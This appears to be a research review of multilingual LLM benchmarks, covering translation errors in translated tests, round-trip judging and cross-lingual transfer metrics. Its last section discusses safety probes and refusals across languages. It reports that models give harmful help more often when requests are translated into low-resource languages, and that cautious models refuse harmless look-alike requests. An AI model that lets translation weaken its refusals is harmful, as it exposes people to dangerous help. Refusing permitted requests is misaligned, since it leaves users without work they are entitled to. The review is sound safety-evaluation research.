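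Burkert and colleagues replaced 22 easy sentences in the test with 22 of the candidates. Their main results use the 50 sentences on which four strong models had the lowest average scores, with scores rescaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 0.82, and the lowest of the 82 model configurations scored 0.40.

Language affected scores more than sentence type did. Averaged over all models, scores were 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The hardest type of sentence averaged 0.62, compared with 0.79 for the simple control sentences. Scores correlated with the amount of web text in each language (correlation of 0.86). Maltese scored 0.74 despite having little web text, perhaps because it is an official EU language with many professional translations.

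### What the judges can't see

The judges compare two English texts, so they don't need to process Fijian or Guarani. To check the judges, Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists score 300 round trips. The judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the linguists', and agreement was about as good for languages with little training data as for the others. The judges were 0.21 points stricter on the five-point scale. Each judge's bias toward models from its own company was very small.

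Individual judges correlated at about 0.83 with each other but only about 0.65 with individual linguists, so the judges may share errors that averaging their scores doesn't remove. Because the search kept sentences with low scores, it was more likely to select sentences that the judges misread. The 300 checked round trips were not chosen to test for this.

Neither the judges nor the linguists saw the intermediate translation, and the same model translated in both directions. A model could translate "it's raining cats and dogs" into Czech word for word, then recognise the English idiom behind the odd Czech sentence and restore it. It would get a perfect score even though a Czech reader might not understand the translation. The near-perfect result for idioms is therefore weaker evidence of good translation than the result for numbers, where a literal translation is usually correct.

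*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) used a different round-trip test, in which English texts were translated through chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back into English. In a separate set of sentences meant to be hard for round trips, idioms and cultural metaphors were the hardest category. On average, 35.3% of these passed, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 65.6%.

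The two results may be compatible. The chain has five translation steps, while *M-GATE* has two. If each step kept the meaning 95% of the time, about 90% of texts would keep their meaning after two steps and 77% after five. The 35.3% also averages over many weaker models, while Burkert and colleagues tested their candidates on frontier models. With only 12 source sentences in the idiom category, a few unusual sentences could affect the result.

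Skorobogat and colleagues used a single judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, and compared round-trip scores with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on model answers. The rank correlation was 0.94. This supports round trips as a general measure of quality, but it comes from six model configurations and seven languages with plenty of training data. It is weak evidence about low-resource languages, where the same study found the largest losses. Gemini 3 Flash had a pass rate of 97.0% on the high-resource chains and 59.2% on the two low-resource ones, where the next best model's rate was 32.0%.

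### How the age of the models changes the answer

Burkert and colleagues attribute the good results on their rejected candidates to progress since 2024 and 2025, when other researchers documented many of these failures. This is plausible, but they tested the candidates only on recent models. Testing them on a model from 2024 would show whether they were ever hard to translate into another language and back.

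Their main results give clearer evidence of progress. From the oldest models in the study (May 2024) to the newest (June 2026), the trend for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The trend for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had less room to rise. The choice of sentences probably doesn't explain the improvement. The 50 sentences were chosen because recent models did badly on them, which should make newer models look worse.

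*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* searched for questions that mislead models from 2024, so a model from late 2026 could score higher on them partly because they weren't chosen to mislead it. Tan and Joty's retrained encoder similarly did better on old attacks than on fresh ones. To measure progress, researchers would need to repeat the search against a current model and count how many questions the search tries before finding a failure.

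## How much of the measured failure comes from the translated test

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* selected its questions because models fail on them, but these benchmarks did not select their items this way. Translation can still distort a model's score, lowering it when an item is mistranslated and raising it when the translation gives the answer away.

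### Removing the answer or revealing it

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of questions that no longer had a valid answer after translation. In a Slovenian version of an MMLU question on moral judgment, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno", so two options were identical. In a Danish maths problem, the distance from Tim's home to school changed from 2 miles to 3 km, so the sum no longer matched the original. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who had grown breasts became a female patient, which changes the diagnosis.

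A translation can also reveal the answer. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from a Ukrainian version of Winogrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap. In it, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of the two escapes damage. The verb after the gap has a neuter ending. "Bed" is neuter in Ukrainian and "blanket" is feminine, so a model can choose "bed" from the grammar alone.

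Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found that translating premises and hypotheses separately reduced the number of words they shared and created a misleading signal, according to the summary in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026). XNLI's translators worked this way, so an encoder that relies on shared words could lose points on XNLI's translated items.

### What translation errors cost

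Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of translation errors using EU20, a set of English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 EU languages. In each of nine languages, a professional translator or linguist checked 25 items. They marked the wrong words, named the type of error (such as a mistranslation, an omission or bad grammar) and rated it major or minor. Four LLMs and xCOMET-XXL, a model trained to find translation errors, then did the same task.

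GPT-5.2 came closest to the human annotators, with an F1 of 0.55 for marking the same stretches of text. The other systems scored between 0.13 and 0.28. The analysis of test scores needs only a yes or no for each item, but even on that the five systems agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random labelling mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

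Eight LLMs answered questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school maths) in English and in translation. The data covered 651 combinations of item and language, and 4,993 answers to translated items. Thellmann and colleagues fitted this model:

Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model. Including E helps separate the effect of bad translations from the effect of questions that are hard in any language.

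A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on which LLM marked the errors. Among items the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Using xCOMET-XXL's labels gave somewhat smaller estimates of 4.6 and 6.2 points. Flaws in the English originals had a weaker and less certain effect.

By GPT-5.2's labels, 63% of the answers were to items with a translation error, and each error lowered accuracy by 6.76 points, so the overall loss was about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. In the same data, the models got 73.0% right in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. Translation errors would therefore account for roughly 30% of the gap.

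The share of measured failure that comes from the translated test is probably larger for strong models, as it may have been for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*. Thellmann and colleagues cite an earlier study of MMLU in Spanish that traced up to 60% of GPT-4's failures to translation errors.

The 30% is also only a correlation. Long or idiomatic questions may be mistranslated more often and also be harder to answer in another language, even when the translation is good. The human annotators corrected each faulty translation, so giving models both versions would directly test whether the translation errors cause the failures.

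Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how the eight models would score if no translation had errors. The predicted scores were about 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the models' order hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that translation errors mostly lower absolute scores without changing the ranking. This is plausible, but the equation above gives an error the same weight for every model. If the predictions came from that equation, they could hardly have changed the order. Estimating the effect of errors separately for each model would be a better check.

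### When opposite premises get the same translation

Finding a mistranslation normally takes someone who knows both languages. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, avoid this by translating an English sentence and its opposite separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong.

Wang and Hu drew their sentences from ACCORD, an English commonsense test that asks models to reason from premises that may contradict everyday facts. They used 710 premises from 71 questions and made a second version of each by switching it from positive to negative or the reverse, for example by changing "does not" to "does". Three translation models then translated both versions into five languages.

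One of these models translated both "refrigerator does not cause ham_to_cook" and "refrigerator does cause ham_to ..." into Swahili as *Tuseme kwamba friji haina kusababisha ham_to_cook*. *Tuseme kwamba* means "let us suppose that", and *haina* is a negative form, so the positive premise was probably the one mistranslated. No Swahili speaker judged the translations for the study.

To see what this does to a test, suppose the question is "Sam leaves a raw ham in the refrigerator overnight. Is it cooked or raw in the morning?" (The question is invented, but the premises are real.)

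| English premise | Answer stored with the item | Answer that follows from the Swahili premise |
|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator does cause ham to cook | Cooked | Raw |
| The refrigerator does not cause ham to cook | Raw | Raw |

In English, a model that reasons from the premise gets both items right, while a model that ignores the premise and relies on everyday knowledge answers "raw" twice and gets one right. In Swahili, the first item no longer has a correct answer, so both models answer "raw" twice and score 50%, and the pair no longer distinguishes them.

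Such collisions were common in Swahili, where the three translation models produced 63, 113 and 67 among the 710 pairs. If a test contained both versions of every premise, with opposite answers, a model that always answers the same text in the same way could score at most 92% with 113 collisions. In Spanish, no translation model produced more than five collisions. Each count is a minimum number of translation errors, because two translations can differ and still both be wrong.

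Ordinary sentences would probably collide less often, because many of the premises contain strings like "ham_to_cook", which translation models rarely encounter. Replacing the underscores with spaces reduced the collisions among the affected premises from 63 to 31 for one translation model. But Wang and Hu also changed how many sentences the model processed at once, which altered a few translations by itself. They didn't test an LLM as a translator or have any model answer the translated questions, so the effect on scores is unknown.

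The study tested whether automatic checks would catch the errors. For each check, it set a cut-off that at least 90 of 100 human translations passed, then compared the shared translation in each of the 113 Swahili collisions with both of its English sources. LaBSE accepted both pairings in 78 cases. A check that translated the Swahili back into English and tested whether the result and the source implied each other accepted both in only 3.

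LaBSE's result is consistent with the Greek study, where every encoder ranked at least 90% of the negation errors correctly, because the encoders in that study had a correct translation to compare with the faulty one. A quality check usually has only one translation and a fixed cut-off, and a missing "not" may not lower the similarity score enough to bring it below the cut-off.

### Traces of English in Chinese benchmarks

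Translated tests could also make models look better than they are. A Chinese item that keeps English word order or phrasing might be easier for a model trained mostly on English. Lin and colleagues call this inflation in scores a "translation tax" and tried to measure it in four ways. They used 228 items from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU and, for the first method, added 100 from the reading-comprehension test Belebele.

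| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare three GPT models on the original English and on English translated back from Chinese | 2.2 points lower after the round trip (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4) |
| Have an LLM rate 30 items for traces of English, and compare the ratings with the score changes | No clear relation |
| Compare scores on translated MMLU and on exam questions written in Chinese | GPT models 0 to 3 points higher on MMLU; DeepSeek 8 and Qwen 12.5 points lower; GLM 4 points higher |
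| Have an LLM rewrite 119 items in more natural Chinese | 2.5 points higher after rewriting (interval −1.7 to 7.1) |

The results give little support to the idea that models exploit traces of English. If they did, more natural Chinese should have lowered their scores, but scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Round-trip translation did lower scores, but errors in the back-translation could explain this. The interval for this drop also includes zero if we leave out GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer.

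Lin and colleagues rely more on a difference between two groups of items. Rewriting raised scores by 10.3 points on items they call "high-residue" and lowered them by 1.5 points on "low-residue" items. They take this as a sign that items with more leftover English are more fragile. However, they sorted the items by the models' answers, not by the items' wording. An item was high-residue if all three GPT models answered it correctly in English and at least one failed in Chinese, and low-residue if all three succeeded in both languages.

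The GPT models therefore had room to improve on the high-residue items but could only get worse on the low-residue ones. Almost any rewording could produce this pattern, for the same reason that a model tends to score higher on a second try at questions selected because it failed them. Rewording the items without making them more natural would control for this.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no single correction can be applied to translated scores, which is reasonable given how much their four methods disagree. They also found that two of the 228 items were entirely different questions in Chinese and English, an error that no correction could repair.

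### Comparing translated tests with native ones

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with Chinese exams. The exams cover different subjects from MMLU, and DeepSeek and Qwen may know more about what Chinese schools teach. In a larger study, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues examined whether a translated test ranks models in the same order as a native one. They ran 29 LLMs on DeepL translations of MMLU and on tests written in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Danish.

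They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the tests agree on about 94% of pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that they agree on about 75%.

High agreement could just mean that large models do better on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore first predicted each native score from the model's size and its Belebele score in that language. They then added its translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation between models this explained. The last column shows whether the improvement remained when they resampled the models and left out one model family at a time.

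| Native test | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained (points) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz (NRK) | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
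| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

The translated test was most useful where the native one covered similar school and university subjects. It added no reliable information about how well models know facts about Sweden. The Swedish test is the only one without answer options, so its format could be part of the reason. The translated test also added little to the Danish citizenship test, which has answer options and mostly local content, and this favours content as the explanation. But the Norwegian quiz also has a lot of local content, and the evidence that the translated test added information there was robust.

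The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, which makes it easier for two tests to agree on their order. Choosing between models of similar quality is harder. Only three of the five best models on the Danish citizenship test were also in the top five on translated MMLU. Comparing rankings also can't reveal translation errors that lower every model's score by the same number of points.

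### Why the gap with English is a poor measure of transfer

Even with perfect translations, the gap between a model's English score and its score in another language is a poor measure of how much ability carries over. In an example with invented numbers, two models each answer two questions many times.

| | Weak model, English | Weak model, Swahili | Strong model, English | Strong model, Swahili |
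|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, share correct | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Question 2, share correct | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 25% | 20% | 75% | 60% |

On each question, both models keep 80% of their English success rate in Swahili, but the strong model is better in English. That difference alone triples the Swahili score, which makes transfer seem better, and widens the gap between the two languages from 5 points to 15, which makes transfer seem worse.

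In the Google DeepMind study *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to correct for this. They ask each question ten times in the source language, usually English, and ten times in each other language. For question i, sᵢ is the share of correct answers in the source language, and tᵢ is the average share across the other languages.

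The general definition is:

HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds

Here E[T | S = s] is the expected success rate in the other languages on questions that the model gets right with frequency s in the source language. Every level of s counts equally, no matter how many questions fall at that level. The factor of 2 gives a model with perfect transfer a score of 1.

With real data, Bajpai and colleagues fit a straight line through zero, t = ms. The integral then reduces to the slope m, and the usual least-squares formula gives:

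HAT = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ²

For the weak model, the score is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0) / (0.5² + 0²) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. For the strong model, the score is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.8. The scores are equal, as they should be.

Comparisons of real models show how the gap can mislead. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test in 29 languages, the gap was 2.7 points for Gemma 3 1B and 6.4 for the much larger Gemma 3 27B, although the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77. The opposite problem appeared on ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.4% outside the source language and GPT-OSS 20B scored 18.0%, but their HAT scores were almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.80.

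The HAT score can be too low for weak models. Suppose a model guesses at random among ten options in every language. It is right 10% of the time everywhere, so it loses nothing outside English. The average of s × t is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the average of s² is larger, at 0.019, because the share correct in ten tries varies by luck. The HAT score is then 0.01 / 0.019, or about 0.53. Gemma 3 1B got only about 17% right in English on a test with up to ten options, so guessing may explain part of its low score.

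The score doesn't correct for bad translations either. If a model always answers an item correctly in English but the translation makes it unanswerable, the HAT score falls just as it would if the model handled the other language poorly. For this reason, Bajpai and colleagues used MGSMv2, a version of the multilingual school maths problem set MGSM in which other researchers had already corrected many translation errors.

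### Progress over time

Bajpai and colleagues used the HAT score to check whether transfer has improved in 20 recent models. In their main analysis, the median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on MGSMv2, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. They found no clear trend on ECLeKTic.

This analysis had an unusual way of grouping the models. A program could move a newer model into the older group if its results fitted the older trend better, which can exaggerate the difference between the groups. Bajpai and colleagues therefore also split the models strictly by whether their training data ended before January 2025, and calculated the medians on questions that they had set aside:

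| Test | Before January 2025 | January 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
| MGSMv2 (maths) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (academic subjects) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| ECLeKTic (facts) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With this split, scores on MMLU-ProX-Lite improve less, but scores on ECLeKTic now improve too. The groups also differ in more than age. All eight older models have open weights, and half of them have 12 billion parameters or fewer, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude models. Comparing models within one family avoids most of this problem. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 0.95 to 0.98 on MGSMv2. On ECLeKTic it rose from 0.64 to 0.69, an increase within the margin of error.

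Transfer on maths and academic questions therefore seems to have improved, and the best models have little room to improve further. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.99 on both tests. Some of this could be because models saw the test questions in training, which Bajpai and colleagues could not rule out. Factual recall still depends more on language. Averaged over all models, the ECLeKTic score was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't, while script made little difference on the other two tests.

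### Better translations and native review

One fix is to translate the question and its options together. Global-MMLU, a widely used translation of MMLU into 42 languages, translated them separately, and people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text. Yukhymenko and colleagues found questions and options in it that didn't fit together grammatically. They also list an error from existing Ukrainian versions of MMLU, where the option "Only I" (a Roman numeral) became "Only me".

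Their own pipeline gives an LLM the whole item and asks for several translations, typically five. In one method, the LLM then combines the best parts of each. In another, called T-RANK, it ranks the translations over several rounds. They are presented in a different order each round because LLM judges tend to favour certain positions. The LLM then corrects the winner by comparing it with the other translations. For the Ukrainian sentence about the wine, the new translation lists all the possible verb endings in brackets. However, the participle that follows still ends in *-o*, which fits "bed" better than "blanket", so the repair may be incomplete.

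Gemini 2.5 Flash rated T-RANK's Ukrainian translation of MMLU better than Global-MMLU's for 8,750 items and worse for 2,016. Yukhymenko and colleagues also ran four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on new and existing translations of four benchmarks. Average scores were higher on the new translations, by 0.9 points on MMLU, 1.6 on HellaSwag, 2.4 on ARC and 3.4 on Winogrande.

A better translation can raise or lower a model's score, although the paper treats higher scores as further evidence of better quality. Restoring an answer lost in translation should help models, while removing a grammatical hint should hurt those that relied on it. On Ukrainian Winogrande, three of the models improved with the new translation, and Gemma 3 12B fell from 61.9% to 58.0%. The scores alone don't show whether Gemma had been using hints or the new translation was worse for some items.

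Professional translators still seem to have an advantage on some tests. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a Bulgarian version of Winogrande made with professional help than on the automatic one, but they scored higher on the automatic versions of HellaSwag and ARC. Higher scores could again come from hints, so a Bulgarian speaker would need to read the items to judge which version is better.

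In the Chinese rewriting experiment, human readers caught errors that an LLM had missed. The LLM passed all 119 rewritten items. One of the researchers then read 50 of them and found one that was impossible to answer because it had lost its list of numbered statements. A second, independent reader rejected four of the 50, including one in which "half-sister" and "stepsister" were confused. When only the items that both readers accepted were counted, the average gain from rewriting fell to 0.9 points.

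## Telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones in many languages

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the examples the model has to tell apart are too different. This matters for safety training, which developers do mostly in English. A model should refuse to help someone kill a person but should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Ideally, it would make this distinction in every language.

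Models have sometimes refused harmful requests less often after translation. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found this for languages with little training data. They asked whether the models failed to recognise these requests as harmful, or recognised the harm and answered anyway. The models' internal vectors still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, so they concluded that recognising the harm and answering anyway fits many of the failures.

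Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that this conclusion depends on comparing harmful requests with clearly harmless ones that look nothing like them. They instead tried harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, much as xSIM++ added near-copies of the correct translation.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. Balani and Panda trained theirs to predict whether a request is harmful. For a request x, they took the vector h(x) at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and computed a score:

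s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled English requests, and σ again turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. Balani and Panda then applied the probe unchanged to translations of the requests into nine languages.

They measured separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, with a tie counting as half. It is the same quantity as A in the formula for the Swiss web pages, so guessing again gives 0.5. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

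AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If translation lowered every score by the same amount, a filter with a fixed cut-off would miss more harmful requests, but the AUROC would stay the same. A fall in AUROC means the order has worsened, so moving the cut-off alone can't repair it.

### An easy test set and a hard one

Each test set has 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. In the easy set, the harmful requests come from AdvBench, a standard safety benchmark, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two classes differ in topic and length.

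The hard set is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built to find models that refuse too much. They wrote 250 safe questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "What's the best way to gut a fish?", that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. They then edited these questions slightly to produce 200 that are clearly unsafe.

Balani and Panda's description of the classes is confusing because one sentence calls the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests". The original XSTest paper makes clear that the 200 unsafe questions form the harmful class and the 250 safe ones form the harmless class.

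As a check, Balani and Panda tried to separate harmful from harmless requests by token count alone. This gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one, XSTest. A probe could therefore get some help from length on the easy set, but almost none on XSTest. The check doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as telltale words.

The two sets differ in both their harmless and their harmful requests. This matters because XSTest's safe questions are easy to separate from some kinds of harmful requests. In *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), probes for five models separated these questions from AdvBench's harmful requests in English with an AUROC of at least 0.996. XSTest seems to be difficult because it pairs safe questions with contrasting harmful ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the harmful requests the same and change only the harmless ones.

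### Results in ten languages

Balani and Panda tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. The table gives the AUROC for each language, with languages grouped by how much training data they have.

| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
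| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

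On the easy set, the probe for Qwen worked almost as well in Swahili as in English. On the hard set, it lost an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle group and 0.276 in the low-resource languages. In Amharic it did little better than guessing. The losses in the low-resource languages are clearly separate from those in the other two groups, which overlap. For example, the loss was larger in Mandarin than in Vietnamese on both models.

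The English row is a monolingual control. In English, the probe separated XSTest's harmful requests from its harmless ones almost perfectly, even though it had not seen those requests in training. The decline therefore appears only when the requests are in another language.

The scores in the other languages, such as 0.993 in French, may slightly overstate how well the probe would do on new requests in those languages. Balani and Panda trained the probe on all the English requests and tested it on translations of the same requests. With 450 requests and vectors of more than 3,500 numbers, a probe can partly memorise its training examples, and it may classify a translation correctly because the translation resembles a memorised example.

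The two columns for each model also come from different layers, because Balani and Panda chose the layer with the best English score for each test set. In Qwen, this was layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. This choice could explain some of the difference between the columns, since the best layer for English may not be the best one for Amharic.

### Whether poor translation explains the decline

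Balani and Panda translated the requests with a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a machine translation model that covers about 200 languages. To check the quality, they used the same model to translate the hard set back into English. They then compared the results with the originals using chrF, a measure based on shared sequences of characters in which identical texts score 100.

Amharic had the lowest chrF, at 55.5, as well as the largest decline. But three other languages had almost the same chrF and very different results on Qwen:

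| Language | chrF after back-translation | Fall in AUROC from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |

Balani and Panda infer from chrF scores that translation quality can't explain why Telugu did so much worse. The scores are reasonable evidence against a general loss of quality, but chrF is poor at detecting the errors that matter most here. In XSTest, one word often decides whether a request is harmful. If a translator took "coke" to mean cocaine, a harmless question would become harmful but keep its harmless label, and chrF would hardly change. Translating back with the same model could also hide an error by restoring the original word, as may have happened with idioms in *M-GATE*.

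We can estimate how bad the translations would have to be to explain the results alone. Suppose that the probe separated all the sound translations perfectly, and that a share g of the requests in each class became so garbled that the probe scored them like a random mixture of harmful and harmless ones. The AUROC would then be:

AUROC = 1 − g/2

No native speakers checked the translations. Errors in them probably account for part of the decline, but the translations would have to be very poor to account for all of it. For errors alone to produce Qwen's scores, about 43% of the requests would have to be garbled in Swahili (0.786) and about 88% in Amharic (0.561). Fewer errors would be enough if they reversed the meaning instead of blurring it.

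Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did have native speakers correct their translations, which were into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the average vector of harmless English requests from that of harmful ones, did the same in each African language, and calculated how much of the English difference reappeared:

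retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the English difference and r_ℓ is the difference in the other language. The share was below 10% for eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model in the main table, and 27% for the other, Swahili in Llama. For six combinations it was slightly negative, so the harmful requests lay, on average, a little towards the harmless side.

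This makes it less likely that bad translation explains everything. However, a low retained share can occur with a high AUROC, because two classes can be close together and still be easy to separate if the requests within each class are very similar. Aziz and colleagues found good separation in Amharic and Swahili, using different prompts and a direction averaged over ten high-resource languages.

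### What else could lower the score

Balani and Panda also considered how the models split words into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer used about 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. The decline tended to be larger in languages that needed more tokens per word, just as accuracy was lower in such languages in *ALEE*. Hindi doesn't fit this pattern well, since it needed slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen but lost only 0.069.

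Resource level still predicted the decline after Balani and Panda adjusted for chrF. Once they also adjusted for the number of tokens, neither factor was statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate two such closely related causes.

They conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness itself gets worse in low-resource languages. Their results don't quite show this, because they never trained a probe on the other languages. A low score means the dividing line learned from English doesn't work in Amharic. The model may still separate harmful from harmless requests in Amharic along a different line. Training and testing a probe on Amharic requests would show whether it does.

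Schwarz's study shows that a similar failure can occur within English. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar wording. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. With a cut-off meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also wrongly flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. New probes trained on matched pairs could make the distinction in all three models tested, so the models did contain the necessary information, but the first probes had learned the wrong boundary.

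A safety test whose harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart can therefore overstate how well a model makes that distinction in another language or between more similar requests. High scores on such a test show that some information survives translation, but not whether the model can still tell a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same words.

### A probe's score and a model's behaviour

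A probe also can't show what the model does with the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows only that the vectors contain the information. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, for example, the direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.16 with the direction linked to refusing, so the two were nearly unrelated (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026).

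Aziz and colleagues provide stronger evidence than a probe score that models can use the signal. They strengthened it inside three models whenever a classifier judged a request harmful, and weakened it otherwise. When they set the cut-off using a few examples from each low-resource language, refusals of harmful requests rose by about 23 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by about 3. However, the harmless requests were easy to tell from harmful ones, so refusals of harmless requests could rise much more on questions like those in XSTest.

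Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested models' behaviour directly with harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones in up to 60 languages. The difference in behaviour between English and other languages was close to zero for some current open models and large for others. Some of the most cautious models also refused many of the harmless requests. So we can't infer how models in general behave from a decline in probe scores for two models.

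Even people disagree about which requests are harmful. When safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' requests, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some thought fictional or softened requests were still harmful, so a model that refuses such a request may not be making a mistake.

### A defence that carried over to Spanish and Chinese

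Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AnchorRep*. AnchorRep is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model less likely to give harmful help. It is trained using a refusal direction calculated from English text. To test whether the protection carried over to other languages, the team gave two models 100 harmful requests in parallel English, Spanish and Chinese versions, with and without AnchorRep, and judged all 1,200 responses by hand.

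| Model | Harmful help in English (%) | In Spanish (%) | In Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B with AnchorRep | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B with AnchorRep | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best evidence for the defence is in Spanish, where Mistral's harmful responses fell from 12 to 2. Its drop in Chinese, from 5 to 2, could easily be chance. Llama gave little harmful help even without the defence, so its results don't show much about whether the defence works.

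This is consistent with Balani and Panda, whose probes also worked well in Spanish and Mandarin, because both are high-resource languages. A defence based on English may work less well in languages with less training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that strengthening an English refusal direction was almost fully effective in Belarusian but only partly effective in Bashkir and Tajik.

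AnchorRep's multilingual test also used only harmful requests. A model that refused everything in Spanish would have scored perfectly, so the result shows that the protection carried over to other languages, but not that the model can still recognise a harmless question, such as how to gut a fish. Testing that would require harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in each language, and native speakers to check that they are still harmless after translation.
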